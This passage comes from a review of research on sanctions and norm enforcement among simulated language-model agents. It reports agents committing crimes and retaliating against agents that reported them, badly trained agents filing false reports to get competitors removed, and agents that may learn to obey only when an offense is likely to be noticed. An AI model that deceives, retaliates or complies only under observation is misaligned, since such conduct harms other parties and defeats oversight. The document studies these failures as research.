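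One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the median time to the sanctioned agent's next crime was one game hour. Anchor averaged about one crime every two hours over these runs, so this is roughly the wait expected if sanctions had no effect.

The researchers attribute Anchor's behavior to its assigned profile, which they say outweighed the sanctions. The profile instructs Anchor to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. The other nine agents could gain just as much from crime but rarely committed any, which is good evidence that the profile made Anchor an offender.

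It is weaker evidence about why the sanctions failed, because crime still paid. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its wages, and a sanction took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes:

| How a report is proven | Average loss per crime | Share of crimes agents would have to report for crime not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 34 | 78% |
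| Signed record | 69 | 38% |

An agent that cared only about influence would also have kept offending. A better test of the profile would be a town where agents report nearly every crime and the record shows that they do. If Anchor kept offending there, the profile would clearly be outweighing the sanctions.

Reporting also exposed the reporters to revenge. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

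### Whether the other residents were deterred

The other nine residents did commit fewer crimes where proof was certain. Their totals over five runs were:

| Study | No enforcement | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, three days per run | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Third, two days per run | Not tested | 28 | 11 |

Their own punishments can't explain the difference in the third study, because they received only three sanctions between them. They may have learned from what happened to Anchor, but their prompts also differed. They were told that a reported crime "is always proven" when there was a signed record, but only that it might be proven when there were witnesses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

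The second study gives some reason to attribute the change in behavior to the announcement. Agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime and seldom did, so there were only 17 sanctions with witnesses and 11 with the record. Residents behaved better with the record, where there were fewer sanctions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been learning mainly from the sanctions of others. But the runs varied a great deal, and five per condition are too few to settle the matter. Enforcement also did not make the town safer overall, since Anchor's crimes rose from 152 without enforcement to about 250 with either kind.

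### Removing violators without reforming them

A group can also follow its norms more closely by removing offenders. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three competitive settings: agents that advertise products on social media, chatbots that compete for users' votes, and fishers that share a lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims. Half of the agents were ordinary models, and the other half were prone to misbehave, either because of their instructions or because the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code. Agents could report one another, and a removed agent earned no further rewards.

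At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The badly trained agents exploited this by filing false reports against their competitors, although their training had not covered reports. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the group lost its well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the others. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because one agent's overfishing harms everyone who depends on the lake.

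Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check the evidence, and weighted each report by the reporter's reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker accepted and f the number it rejected. The checker examines an accused agent once the reputations of those reporting it add up to two-thirds, which is a new agent's starting reputation. Three false reports lower a reputation from 0.67 to 0.33. An agent can repair this by mixing in true reports, so the most robust version makes each false report more damaging than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, the same three reports lower the reputation to 0.10.

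The researchers scored each method by how well it removed violators while keeping compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With the badly trained agents, the scores were:

| What happens after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check first, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
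| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weight by reputation, with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Among the chatbots, removing agents that made false reports did worse than chance, because one rejected report was enough to remove an agent and well-behaved agents also make mistakes.

Missing reports were also a problem, since no way of weighing reports can make up for violations that go unreported. In early trials, the chatbots concentrated on writing good answers and overlooked obvious violations by their opponents. Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had done something worth reporting.

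None of these scores shows that any agent became more compliant. Suppose half of a group breaks a norm in 40 percent of rounds and the other half in 5 percent, for an average of 22.5 percent. Removing half of the worse members lowers the average to about 17 percent, although no one has changed. A removed agent has no chance to improve, and the others see only that it is on the list, not what it did or who reported it. They might become more careful in general, but the list gives them little help in working out which norm was broken. Listing the reason for each removal and comparing how often the remaining agents broke that norm before and after would show whether they learn from it.

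### When agents punish the wrong behavior

Sanctions can also fail because of how agents use them. The students in Andrighetto and colleagues' experiment contributed more to the common pool once they could punish one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran much the same game with small open models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

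*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests one reason sanctions may not increase contributions among language-model agents. In several of the smaller models tested, agents that contributed more received more punishment. This discourages giving, and an observer who took the sanctions as a guide would conclude that the group disapproved of generosity. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, directed its punishments at low contributors instead. Yet the option to punish slightly reduced contributions at every model size, whereas it raised contributions among people by about twelve tokens. Much larger models may behave differently.

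### Offenses that nobody notices

All of these methods depend on someone noticing the offense, so a common objection to learning from sanctions is that it teaches an agent what people notice rather than what is wrong.

If an agent learns by updating its weights, a penalty deters it only when it follows offenses often enough, as in the berry world. An agent that can tell when others are likely to notice an offense will learn to obey only then. A heavier penalty would make up for some of the missed offenses, but it would also make every mistaken punishment more damaging.

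For agents that learn from context, the problem is more one of belief, because they can take an unpunished offense to mean that the behavior is allowed. *PAVE* (2026), which describes a design for simulated societies, draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people imitate behavior they see go unpunished. Okamoto and colleagues found some sign of this in Penny. News that another office had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two of the twelve models, although nobody had suggested that the rule had changed.

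The objection is strongest against agents that learn only from sanctions. A rule stated in words also covers cases that nobody sees, and an agent that counts breaking a norm as a loss in itself, like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, has a reason to follow the rule in those cases. But if such an agent infers norms only from sanctions, it will miss norms whose violations usually stay hidden.

People also tend to look hardest for the things they mind most, so what they notice is not arbitrary. It is hard to distinguish acts that a group tolerates from acts that it would punish if it knew about them. Offenses discovered late are especially useful for this because they show how people react to something they had missed.
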